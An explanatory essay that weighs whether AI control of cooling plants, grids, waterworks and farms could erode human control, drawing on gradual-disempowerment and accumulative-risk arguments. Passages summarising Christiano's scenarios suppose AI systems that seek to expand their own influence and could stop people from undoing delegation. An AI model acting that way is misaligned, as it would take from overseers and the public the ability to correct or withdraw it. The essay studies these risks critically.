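# Can many small AI optimisations of energy, water and land systems add up to a loss of human control?

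## What is being automated, and what the claim says

Environmental systems are the engineered and natural systems through which people manage energy, water, air, heat, land and living resources. Examples include power grids, waterworks, irrigation schemes and office cooling systems. Engineers have automated parts of them for decades, mostly with fixed rules. In the last ten years or so, they have begun to add machine learning, software that fits its behaviour to data instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Much of the new software performs optimisation, which means choosing the actions that score best on a stated measure, such as least energy used, within stated limits.

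Each such project tends to be small and easy to justify. The dispute is over whether many of them together could leave people unable to control the systems they depend on. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and Kulveit and co-authors' argument about gradual disempowerment both allow for roughly this outcome. Other writers expect accidents and ecological damage but think people will stay in charge, and still others think engineering and regulation can contain the risk.

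### One cycle of a cooling controller

A control loop has five parts. Sensors measure the state of the equipment, a model predicts what a change of settings would do, an objective scores the predictions, limits rule some settings out, and actuators (valves, pumps, fans and compressors) carry out the choice. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop with all five. DeepMind and Google, working with the building-controls company Trane Technologies, ran it on two chiller plants, one on a university campus and the other in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that circulates through a large building and releases the heat outdoors, typically through cooling towers. The controller uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns to make better choices from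 the rewards that followed earlier ones.

A cycle lasts five minutes. It starts with 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, water flow rates and which machines are on. The software then generates about 100,000 candidate actions, each a list of twelve setpoints (target values, such as the temperature to which a chiller should bring its water) together with on-off commands. Every candidate already respects the limits on the actions themselves, of which there were 59. For each candidate a set of neural networks predicts the plant's energy use over the period ahead, and also 24 measurements that have to stay within bounds. The networks differ slightly, because each began training from different random values, and the spread of their predictions, $\sigma$, serves as a gauge of uncertainty. If $\mu$ is the average prediction for one of the bounded measurements and $u$ is its upper bound, a candidate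 survives only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\alpha$ sets how cautious the controller should be when the networks disagree. Among the survivors the software normally takes the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. On some cycles it tries a less certain action in order to learn from the result.

All this has to finish within about a minute. The chosen action then goes to the building's management system, which runs safety checks and can alter the action before passing it on. An ordinary controller inside each chiller physically reaches the setpoint, so the learned controller adds to the older control loops rather than replacing them. The networks retrain once a day on the data up to that day.

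The team tested the learned controller for three months at each site, alternating it daily with Trane's rules. It used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the bounds about as often. Some of the saving came from cooling the water in the cooling towers further than the rules did in some conditions. This uses more power in the towers, but it makes the chillers so much more efficient that the plant uses less power overall.

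The trial also showed how such a loop can go wrong. The objective covers only energy, so the system protects comfort and machinery only where someone has set limits for them. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permissible action. Temperature sensor readings drifted over time and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The networks' predictions were accurate but often hardly depended on the actions, because the old rules had varied their settings so little that the historical data showed almost nothing about the effects of changing them.

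In a cooling plant, faults like these reduce comfort or waste some electricity. A wastewater plant can have the same kind of control loop for the blowers that push air into its tanks of bacteria. The objective is again to save energy, but a badly chosen limit could let ammonium through to a river.

### Forecasts, advice and closed-loop control

How much a software fault matters depends partly on whether a person or the software acts on the output. Forecasting software only predicts. Advisory software proposes an action for a person to approve. Closed-loop control software reads sensors and changes equipment settings without a person approving each change.

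The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses two forecasting tools described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much charge the batteries on the grid will hold. The other forecasts demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers who can change their consumption at short notice. Both look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Staff use them to spot and analyse problems. A bad forecast can mislead staff, but it affects the grid only if someone acts on it.

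In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. It is the best-documented case of AI used only for advice, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned from the system, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the same savings were possible without the manual step. By 2018 the software was setting the equipment directly.

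This episode shows one way people stop approving an AI's decisions. The change came about because approving good advice over and over was tedious, not because of an accident or a shortage of staff. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including a second check by the local control system and a return to the old rules whenever an operator chooses to leave AI control. The developers also held the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and said they would widen the range as the technology matured. Cooling efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by around 30% some nine months later, on the companies' own figures and against their own historical baseline.

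Researchers are still building advisory tools, and a recent example from wastewater treatment shows why human approval matters. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a simulator that operators can use to predict the effect of changing the oxygen setpoint. In two test periods, it predicted less ammonium when the setpoint went down and more when it went up. Normally the opposite would be expected, because the bacteria that remove ammonium need oxygen. The paper cautions against treating this result as a general rule for aeration, because the response depends on the state of the process. An experienced operator would probably question a suggestion based on such a prediction, whereas a closed loop would act on it unless one of its limits prevented it.

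The largest claim for closed-loop control comes from water supply. According to GI Hub (2020), an infrastructure body that the G20 set up, a product called Aquasuite OPIR provides control for over 50% of all water systems in the Netherlands, including Amsterdam's supply network, and improves energy efficiency by 5–10%. GI Hub also credits a pressure-control product in Cape Town with 58% fewer pipe bursts. These figures are old, and they read like the suppliers' own because the contacts on the page include sales managers. GI Hub is also unclear about whether the technology acts without human approval. It first says the technology operates pumps and valves in real time, then says it gives recommendations that trained workers should check before acting. The Dutch figure may well be right, but it does not show how many of those systems run without approval.

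### How far adoption had gone by 2026

On the available evidence, machine learning in environmental systems was used mostly for forecasting and monitoring by 2025 and 2026, and much less often for control. The evidence is patchy and lacks a common measure, so this is a judgement rather than a count.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says adoption of AI is slow, partly because it is hard to explain what the models do. It also lists as obstacles incomplete and scattered data, few staff with the right training, and security standards that restrict cloud computing. In August 2025, ERCOT still used fixed rules to detect faulty market prices, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement was in development.

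Building cooling has gone further, though only scattered projects followed DeepMind's work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists the two Trane trials, an energy system for the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, and a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe where learning software took control of heating and cooling in 2020. Outside buildings, it adds a gas-turbine tuner that Siemens Energy and Dubai's utility developed in 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is stricter, treating the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which partly answers that objection. Whether the software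 used reinforcement learning matters little for human control, since either way it changed the settings without waiting for approval. The reported savings should also be discounted, for the reason given in the title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026).

Learned control of wastewater treatment was still largely at the research stage. Sacile (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, trained aeration controllers with operating data from SUEZ, a large French water company. In a simplified model of the process, rather than a live plant, the controllers lowered energy use and kept oxygen levels stable. Sacile also interviewed fifteen regulators, utility managers and researchers in Italy, France and the Netherlands, and identified fragmented governance, weak infrastructure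 and a poor understanding of AI as barriers to adoption.

Farming has the best statistics, but they are also the least clear. The US Department of Agriculture asks farmers in odd-numbered years whether they use precision agriculture. Its *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 27% did in 2023 and 22% in 2025. The question covers satellite guidance for tractors, yield maps, drones, electronic ear tags and robotic milking, so it measures the use of digital equipment in general, not AI. It also counts farms, not acres, and a place with $1,000 of sales in a year counts as a farm, so the share of farmland under such methods could be much higher than 22%. The fall may be noise, but the figures show no surge in use.

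Public agencies mostly use AI for monitoring. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025) collects cases from around the world, such as tracing coastal erosion in Japan, finding illegal brick kilns in Bangladesh and checking photographs of timber loads in Romania. In nearly all of them, the AI produces a map, a flag or an alert, and an official decides what to do.

### Fixed rules, learned controllers and general-purpose agents

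"AI" here covers several kinds of technology, and arguments about risk often switch between them. Kroposki (2025) notes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that the power industry has used AI for decades, if one counts expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge in rules.

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of automation. Trane's controller was a program with rules for when to switch each machine on and what setpoint to give it. A thermostat is a smaller example. The same inputs always produce the same action, and an engineer can read the rule and see why.

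Model predictive control is a slightly more advanced form of automation. Engineers write a mathematical model of the process, and software uses it to calculate the best next action. This does not require machine learning. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) applies the method to a standard benchmark model of a large plant, cutting the energy cost of aeration while maintaining biogas production.

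A machine-learned controller, like the one in the cooling trials, builds its model from data. The one in the trials retrained every day, so the same sensor readings could produce a different action a month later, and nobody can look up the reason in a list of rules.

A general-purpose AI agent, by contrast, is a system, usually built on a large language model, that can plan and use software tools across many kinds of task. ERCOT lists only potential uses for language models, such as suggesting adjustments to operators in an emergency. It also lists their weaknesses for this work, including little training data from power engineering, no built-in safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

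These distinctions matter because much of the evidence on automated failures in environmental systems concerns fixed rules. Some of it also applies to newer software. If a thousand devices disconnect at the same voltage because they share a factory setting, the problem is that they all react quickly and in the same way, and a thousand copies of one neural network could do the same. But the evidence does not support conclusions about behaviour that depends on learning or planning. Failures of badly set relays do not show that a learning system would get around a limit, and a good safety record for simple rules does not guarantee that agents with a much wider choice of actions will be safe.

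### Harms that add and harms that compound

The claim is about how harms accumulate. They can simply add up, with each leaving the next unchanged, or they can compound, with each step raising the chance or size of harm from later steps, so that the total exceeds the sum of the separate harms.

Suppose that ten automation projects each go wrong once, and that a single failure costs 1 unit of damage. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, the total is 10. Now suppose that each failure makes the next one 20% more costly, perhaps because it uses up repair crews or spare capacity. With a growth factor $r$ of 1.2, the total over $n$ failures is

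$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1}$$

which comes to about 26 for ten failures. For twenty failures simple addition gives 20 and compounding gives about 187.

The factor can also fall below 1. If people learn from each failure and the next does 20% less damage, ten failures add up to about 4.5 units, and the total never reaches 5 however many more follow. Leonard Lee, who directs the risk institute that published Orenstein's toolkit, writes more generally in its foreword that risks can compound and cascade across systems, but can also balance and counteract each other. Much of the disagreement between the pessimists and the engineers is about whether $r$ stays above 1 once people notice the damage and respond.

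Correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share a cause, is easy to confuse with compounding. Suppose ten controllers each fail on one day in a hundred, in a region that can cope with two failures at once but not three. If they fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once in 24 years. If they run the same software and always fail together, the region will be overwhelmed three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases and no failure makes a later one worse, but the shared software causes more harm because the failures happen on the same day.

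### Three claims of rising strength

People who call the automation of environmental systems dangerous may mean different things. The mildest claim, which few would dispute, is that automation causes local accidents and local damage. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, report that many farmers use precision technology incorrectly and apply more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, in the hope of a bigger harvest. The extra fertiliser harms soil and water, even though the equipment may be working as its designers intended.

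A stronger claim is that interactions between deployments cause system-wide harm. Galaz and colleagues define systemic risks as those that "evolve from networked interactions in complex systems". The candidates they discuss include cascades, in which one component's failure overloads or disconnects others, and loss of resilience. Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep or recover its function, and it can be lost when managers pursue efficiency too hard. Galaz and colleagues call these risks possible and offer them as starting points for research. The evidence at the time justified that caution.

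The strongest claim is that the process ends in permanent loss of human control. People have lost control when they cannot correct, override or withdraw automated systems without intolerable consequences. The loss is permanent if they cannot regain that ability.

Evidence of local accidents does not establish system-wide harm, because something has to connect the accidents. A drifting sensor in one chiller plant does not affect the plant across town. Trouble spreads between them only if they have a physical link, such as a power line with too little spare capacity, or a shared cause, such as the same faulty update, and if whatever normally damps the disturbance also fails. The fertiliser case is a partial exception. A thousand farms that each spread a little too much nitrogen can ruin the lake they all drain into, even though their software never exchanges a signal. This system-wide harm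 is the sum of separate excesses, so it would support a worry about pollution but not one about interacting machines.

The step from system-wide harm to permanent loss of control is longer, because control depends on whether people can still intervene, not on how much damage occurs. A blackout across several states is a disaster, but if engineers restart the grid and rewrite the settings that failed, they have kept control throughout. A water company might lose control over twenty years without a serious incident, as its staff forget how to run the pumps by hand and the old rules fall out of date. Google's operators could leave AI control in 2018 because working rules were still there to take over, presumably at the cost of a higher electricity bill. Accident records are weak evidence of whether operators elsewhere could do the same, so somebody has to test this by switching off the automation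 and seeing who can run the plant.

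## The view that small steps lead to permanent loss of control

The strongest case for permanent loss of control has to draw on papers that are not mainly about energy, water or land systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how a society that AI has weakened could collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how institutions that no longer need human work could stop serving people. In both accounts, many ordinary decisions to use AI can cause the harm, even if no AI plots against people.

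### Four stages from a small fault to collapse

Kasirzadeh defines existential risks as risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity's prospects never recover. Most writers on such risks from AI have imagined a sudden event, typically a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

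Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She divides the process into four stages. The first is perturbation, when something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model. The effects then propagate through a network, as trouble at one power station can spread through a grid. Next they compound, either because one AI system builds on another's mistaken output or because a disturbance grows as it travels round a loop. The last stage is a catastrophic transition, when the system has passed some threshold and a small push changes the behaviour of the whole.

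Suppose a rainfall model starts to underestimate storms. The software that manages a reservoir relies on the model and keeps the water too high, and a hydropower company plans its output around those levels. One wet week then floods a town that the old safety margin would have protected. This example covers the first three stages and perhaps a local version of the fourth. The transition Kasirzadeh describes is far larger because it involves economies, governments and armed forces together.

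What brings a society to that point is the loss of its ability to correct itself. As AI-related troubles build up in different places, each new one becomes more likely to worsen the others than to prompt a repair. Kasirzadeh sets this out in words and diagrams, but a small calculation shows how much depends on it. Let $R_t$ be a society's resilience in year $t$, $d$ the resilience it loses to disruptions each year, and $g$ the amount it restores:

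$$R_{t+1} = R_t - d + g$$

If resilience starts at 100 and each year loses 5 units and regains 4, it falls to 40 after 60 years, when a shock of 40 units is enough to cause collapse. If yearly repair $g$ shrinks with resilience $R_t$, always equalling 4% of it, resilience falls to 40 after about 31 years. If people respond to the damage by restoring 6 units a year, it never falls that far. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if repair lags behind damage for a long time, and it is much more alarming if each setback also damages the means of repair.

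### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do.

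Environmental systems appear twice in the story. "Sustainability assistants" optimise the use of resources in cities, but they play no part in causing the disaster. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers it, after years of increasingly sophisticated attacks on grids through networks of hijacked household devices. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Disinformation has left people too divided to restore order. AI errors that did little harm in calm conditions become serious and spread to healthcare and communications. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint recovery.

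This scenario describes a deliberate attack on a fragile society, and it gives almost no support to the idea that optimising resource use is itself dangerous. An attacker would choose the grid whether or not AI had been tuning it, because everything else runs on electricity. Optimisation could matter if it used up the spare capacity a grid needs to recover, but the scenario does not include that step. Its ending also differs from loss of control, because after a collapse there might be little automation left running, and the survivors could be free to operate the remaining pumps by hand.

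One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, so trouble in one region can quickly become global, as it did with COVID-19. This is a good answer about how far and how fast a collapse could spread, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered within a few years.

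The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage because it shows where monitoring is necessary, and she proposes computer simulations to test and refine the idea. She leaves the task of locating the critical thresholds to other work. She also acknowledges that researchers still have to model how the feedback changes over time and validate those models against historical data and controlled experiments.

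She concludes only that she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which a reader who finds both far-fetched could accept. Other philosophers have still found the distinction useful. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on it to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of humanity's chances of survival needs a wider range of ways in which an existential threat could arise.

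### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
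4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the others. A rich company can influence the law, for instance, and the law can then make it richer.
6. If the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end unable to keep themselves alive.

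The argument relies mainly on society's dependence on human work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. The closest available test is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, while citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics. This comparison gives the argument some support, but Norway has both large oil revenues and a secure democracy, which suggests that existing institutions matter too.

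Competition is the main reason people might let this happen. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, so skills can disappear before AI can do the work. At a waterworks, for example, young engineers might stop learning to run the plant by hand before the software can handle every emergency.

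Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they rely entirely on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues still want better measurement of human influence, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

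### Delegation that is hard to reverse

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told an earlier version of this story in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He described two forms of catastrophe that he thought were more likely than a malicious AI catching its makers by surprise. In the slow one, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and they get less of what they can't. In the sudden one, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. A shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack then makes automated systems fail one after another, and people depend on them too much to recover.

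The slow version applies readily to environmental systems. Electricity use is much easier to measure than the health of a river, and the cooling controller that Trane and DeepMind tested had an objective that covered only energy. The sudden version requires software with the means to gain influence, and a program that can only choose settings for a chiller plant lacks those means.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take work back from AI. He imagined them delegating it to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way of getting the work done, and the workers would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to undo the change. The first obstacle can exist without the second. For example, a city might be unable to do without its automated pumps even though they would never prevent anyone from switching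 them off.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the phrase "erosion of control" for a related danger. Automation takes particular decisions out of people's hands, and the worry is that people will also lose control of pivotal decisions and become powerless. The paper proposes keeping AI systems under direct human control and giving them the duties of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness about their actions, and getting consent for important decisions. The systems should also help operators forecast long-term effects. Without such forecasts, a water manager with full authority to refuse could approve every pumping schedule for twenty years and not realise that the schedules were emptying an aquifer.

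### What it takes to extend the argument to infrastructure

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses infrastructure only briefly. In the worst outcome it describes, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the infrastructure people need because human customers have too little money. The software that runs the grid could still work perfectly, delivering electricity to whoever paid. Most people would go without electricity because they had lost their income, and automating the grid would have little to do with it.

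The claim that automating infrastructure in itself takes control away from people assumes, among other things, that the people who operate it hold real power on the public's behalf. Operators do have some such power, since they can strike or refuse an order to cut off a town. But a modern waterworks has a small staff, and the public influences it mainly as customers and voters, often through a regulator. A company could automate every job in its control room and still have to answer to that regulator.

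The argument therefore also depends on people outside the plant losing influence. Regulators might stop understanding the software, or utilities might earn most of their money from a few automated industries and take less interest in households, as an oil-funded government takes less interest in its taxpayers. Either could happen, but putting a learned controller on a pump would not necessarily lead to it.

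The view also depends on the premise that software comes to decide what a system is for as well as how to run it. Choosing a pump's speed differs from choosing whether farms or homes get water in a drought. A defender of the view could answer that the first kind of choice can easily become the second without anyone noticing. For example, a schedule that saves energy may also determine which district has low water pressure in a heatwave, and nobody may realise that this was a political choice.

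Kulveit and colleagues also have in mind a more general kind of AI than infrastructure controllers, one that can replace people in almost every role. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart that starts with AI with general capabilities, then moves through the displacement of human labour to the loss of human autonomy. A chiller controller lacks those general capabilities. Extending the argument to infrastructure requires either showing that many narrow controllers could have the same effect or assuming that general-purpose agents will eventually run the plants.

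### Critics and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group imagine societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his reading, the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and they assume AI spreads at much the same pace everywhere. As evidence that people do resist, he cites the English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rural rioters who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who recently went on strike and demanded protection against AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so he expects some countries to restrict it and others to press ahead, with conflict likely within and between them.

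Part of Jedlička's criticism is unfair. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag because she allows for local recoveries, and she describes a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest and revolution, but expect states with AI surveillance and autonomous forces to suppress them. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kasirzadeh is vaguest about why damage should keep outpacing repair once people can see it, and his criticism is strongest on that point.

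For infrastructure, the criticism is only partly reassuring. Workers smashed looms because they could see that the looms were harming their livelihoods. Few people will protest about the oxygen setpoint at a wastewater plant, so automation there could meet less resistance than it does in film studios. But a blackout or a contaminated water supply gets attention at once, so the corrective feedback Jedlička describes would probably start with the first serious failure. It would do least to correct a slow loss of competence that never causes one. He also stresses how hard it can be to reverse a technical choice once others have built around it, as Britain found with railway gauges, which supports the pessimists' view.

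A more economic objection is that people could keep their influence without working, by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's answer that ownership does not preserve power when technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Jan Kulveit replied to these objections in February 2025 in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He compares them to a shell game, because each objector trusts some other institution to keep people in charge. He agrees that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but argues that all of them are coming to rely less on people at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that one institution will stay healthy. It is weaker as an argument that every institution will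 fail, because it assumes that institutions stay under human control mainly because they need human labour. That assumption is doubtful in sectors such as water supply, where control comes mostly from customers and regulators.

The dispute is partly about where the process leads rather than how it starts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls "very rough", agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and economically productive, and that AI would remove that constraint once it made human labour obsolete.

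### Definitions and formal models

Gradual disempowerment still had no settled definition in mid-2026, even for military systems alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it for those systems, and warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded their authority.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that survivors are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The paper's illustrative notation represents these conditions separately. One quantity describes how much influence people have in a given state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another falls as the estimated probability of permanent loss rises. A population could have little influence today but a good chance of recovering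 it, or plenty of influence today but a high estimated probability of losing it permanently. The paper also states that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified economic model in which AI takes over all remaining human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, prosperity would be a poor sign of safety. Infrastructure could behave similarly, with faults becoming rarer each year while fewer people know how to handle them.

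*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a single person using a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, so a test at launch showing that no single answer can do much harm soon goes out of date. Suppose a plant operator checks nine in ten recommendations and catches every bad one among them. If a year of good advice leads the operator to check only one in ten, the share of bad recommendations that reach the equipment rises from 10% to 90%, even though the software is no worse. The operators of Google's data centres went further and openly asked for the approval step to be removed.

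*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes an individual user's trust in AI from a society's loss of power, but suggests a link between them. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values, and such teams would then do more and more of the important work.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain of causes leading from small steps to permanent loss of control. In its account, institutions come to treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to AI. People's abilities then weaken until they can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible even though they can still vote. The early stages are plausible and can be measured. The claim of irreversibility is much bolder, because people who are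 out of practice can usually practise again.

### The infrastructure argument in numbered steps

With the missing premises put in, the argument for environmental systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Operators keep replacing fixed rules and human approval with learned closed-loop control, because each project saves money or energy.
2. The controllers share software, suppliers, data or physical links, so many can fail together or pass trouble on.
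3. Staff lose the skills and equipment they would need to run the systems without the automation.
4. Failures do damage faster than people repair it, or dependence grows so quietly that nobody sees anything to repair.
5. Owners, regulators and governments fail to step in, because competition punishes delay or because they no longer understand what they oversee.
6. Correcting, overriding or withdrawing the automation comes to cost more than people can bear.
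7. People never regain the ability to do any of these at a bearable cost.

If all seven premises hold, people have permanently lost control of the systems that supply their water, power and food. Each uncertain premise lowers the chance that all seven hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give all seven together a chance of about 21%. Other routes might lead to the same outcome, so this is not an estimate of the total risk.

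Premise 1 has some support, though adoption was slow and uneven by 2026. Whether premises 2 and 3 hold varies from one system to another, and an engineer can check. Jedlička's criticism applies most directly to premises 4 and 5. Premise 6 is more plausible than it may sound, because it does not require very advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

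The weakest premise is the seventh. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also observes that control can be lost at a lower level without being lost at a higher one. If a shift team cannot run its pumps by hand, it has lost control in the plant, but the company can still change its supplier, a regulator can demand a working manual mode, and a government can pay to rebuild one. The loss is permanent only if all of these remedies fail, and keep failing for as long as anyone might try them.

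Engineers could relearn their trade one plant at a time with the automation still running, so a city would not have to go without water while they did. A stronger argument for permanent loss of control is that demand may grow until only automated control can meet it, in which case no amount of training would bring back a manual alternative. Turning the automation off could well become unbearable, but people would still be able to correct it, for instance by replacing one controller with another whose objective they had chosen.

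The best arguments for permanence involve a different kind of AI from the ordinary controllers that run chillers and pumps. Kulveit and colleagues rely on AI that outperforms people across the economy and strengthens the state against them. Christiano relies on AI workers that could stop anyone from undoing the change. With ordinary controllers, the main obstacle to taking back control is expense, and a city that could not afford to do so in an emergency might manage it over twenty years. Premise 7 would be much stronger if general-purpose agents ran the utilities and could resist attempts to change them.

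## The view that optimisation makes systems fragile without removing human control

Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre and his co-authors worry that people who manage a forest or a stretch of farmland for a few outputs can destroy its ability to withstand a drought or a pest. This could happen even if nobody loses control of the software. It can do exactly what its owners want, they can be free to switch it off, and their staff can still know how to manage without it. The damage could be permanent, because switching off the software would not restore the lost resilience.

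### Four risks, 1,114 companies and 186 documents

In their 2021 paper Galaz and colleagues looked at farming, forestry and the harvesting of the sea, and identified four kinds of risk:

- Biased algorithms can give bad advice, for instance when a company trains a model on large industrial farms and smallholders then rely on it, or when a changing climate makes old data a poor guide.
- Access is unequal. Large farms can spread the cost of equipment over more land, and the firms that collect farmers' data may use it to charge some of them more or tie them to unfavourable contracts.
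- Shocks can spread through newly connected systems, whether they begin with an internal fault or an attack. In June 2021 ransomware forced many American meat plants to shut down.
- The pursuit of efficiency can cost an ecosystem its resilience.

Bias and unequal access are largely problems of fairness, though bad advice to many farms at once could also threaten food supplies. The risks that could make a whole system fragile are lost resilience and shocks that spread.

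To see where the technology was going, Galaz and colleagues searched Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and investors, and found 1,114 companies selling sensors, robotics or AI-supported analysis for farming, forestry and fish farming. Most of the activity was in farming. The United States had the most companies, but China had almost 3.5 times as much investment, the most of any country. Worldwide investment from 2007 to 2020 totalled $8.5 billion. These figures show that investors expected a market, but they are little evidence of how many fields any software manages. They also include plain sensors and connected devices, so they overstate the role of machine learning.

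The team also counted keywords in 186 published documents of principles for responsible AI use. Words for social values such as fairness and privacy were much more common than words for environmental ones. Galaz and colleagues call this a rough and imperfect measure, but other reviews have found a similar pattern. In *Position*, the computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz (2026) cites analyses in which only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, sustainability or ecosystems. This is good evidence that the guidelines neglect environmental risks, but it doesn't show that those risks are large.

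The 2021 paper contains very little measured harm. One of its 13 questions for future research is whether wider use of AI leads to simpler farmland and forests, and so to a loss of resilience. That is the central claim of this view, so even the view's best-known statement treats it as an open question. Galaz and colleagues expect the question to be hard to answer because many forces besides technology change how people use land. They also find it hard to tell, so early on, whether the risks are intrinsic to AI or come from using any new technology before the rules have caught up.

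### How higher output can mean less resilience

Galaz and colleagues write that more efficient use of resources is "not dangerous in and of itself" and may well be desirable in engineered systems such as energy and traffic. They are concerned about living systems. Industrial farmland produces a lot of a few crops, but it has lost much of its biodiversity and some of its capacity to regulate floods and the climate. Many of the species that declined did useful work, such as breaking down dead plants, eating pests or pollinating crops. A landscape with fewer species has fewer ways to cope with a drought or a new pest. It may then undergo what ecologists call a regime shift, an abrupt and sometimes irreversible change to a different state.

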